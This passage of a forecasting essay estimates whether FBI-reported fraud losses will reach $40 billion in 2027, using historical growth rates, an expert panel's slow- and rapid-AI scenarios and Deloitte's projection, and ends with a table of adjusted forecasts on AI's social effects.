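Total losses were $20.9 billion in 2025, so they would have to multiply by 1.92 in two years. The FBI's totals since 2020 contain four two-year periods:

- 2020 to 2022: multiplied by 2.5
- 2021 to 2023: multiplied by 1.8
- 2022 to 2024: multiplied by 1.6
- 2023 to 2025: multiplied by 1.7

One of the four periods was fast enough, which gives a base rate of (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.33 and an interval of 0.05 to 0.72. The periods overlap, so the real uncertainty is wider. If losses keep growing at about 27%, their average rate over the past three years, they will reach about $33.5 billion.

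Losses grew fastest before generative AI was widely available, rising by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. In the three years after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, they rose by 21%, 33% and 26%. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom inflated the earlier figures, so the slowdown doesn't prove that AI is harmless. But anyone who says AI is already driving the total has to explain why losses grew faster before generative AI was widely available.

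The expert panel provides a second estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the FBI's totals in two worlds:

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Interpolating between the panel's 2026 and 2028 forecasts gives about $30 billion for 2027 if AI progress is slow and $39 billion if it is rapid. So Deloitte's number is close to the panel's forecast for rapid progress and well above its forecast for slow progress.

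The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid world would be at least $93 billion in 2031. If we scale down their uncertainty for the shorter period, the chance of losses reaching $40 billion by 2027 is about 48% in the rapid world and about 11% in the slow one.

How much weight should the rapid world get? In Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters had underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress most, along with the general public, and AI experts had been too slow as well. That is a good reason to give rapid progress more weight than a typical forecaster would. But a forecast about 2027 depends on what criminals do with AI next year, and the panel defined its scenarios by what AI can do in 2030. With a weight of 30%, the chance of $40 billion is:

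0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.11 = 0.22

A weight of 70% gives 0.37. The base rate of 0.33 lies between the two results, so a range of 0.2 to 0.4 is reasonable.

Banks could reduce losses from fraud. Deloitte describes JPMorgan using language models to catch e-mail fraud and Mastercard scanning a trillion data points to judge whether a card payment is genuine. Better security reduced card fraud as a share of online sales, but merchants and banks bore most of those losses, which gave them a reason to prevent them. In most investment scams the victims send the money themselves and American banks seldom have to refund it, so the banks have less reason to stop the scams. Britain has required banks to refund most victims of such scams since October 2024, and a fall in losses there relative to the United States would be a sign that the banks' response works.

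Deloitte estimated that email fraud using generative AI could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. This part of its forecast already looks unlikely, because business email compromise of every kind cost $3.0 billion in 2025, only slightly more than the $2.7 billion it cost in 2022.

### The adjusted forecasts

| Question | Starting rate | Adjusted range | Resolves | What would move it most |
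|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made content voids or decides the 2028 presidential election | 1.4% to 2.8% | 1% to 6% | End of 2029 | A proven case in another country |
| Fewer voters say the 2028 election was run well than in 2024 | 0.46 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Late 2028 | Which party wins |
| Americans spend less time with friends in person in 2030 than in 2025 | 0.41 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Mid-2031 | The time-use figures for 2026 and 2027 |
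| AI companions cause a visible national rise in depression by 2030 | None | 5% to 15% | 2031 | A trial lasting a year or more |
| Losses reported to the FBI reach $40 billion in 2027 | 0.33 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Spring 2028 | The total for 2026 |
| Losses mentioning AI reach $40 billion in 2027 | None | Below 1% | Spring 2028 | A change in how the FBI counts them |

The fraud forecast will be the first to get a useful update, when the FBI publishes its total for 2026, probably next spring. If the total is $25 billion, the panel's median for slow progress, losses would have to grow by 60% in 2027 to reach Deloitte's figure. If it is $31 billion, they would have to grow by 29%, which is about their recent growth rate.
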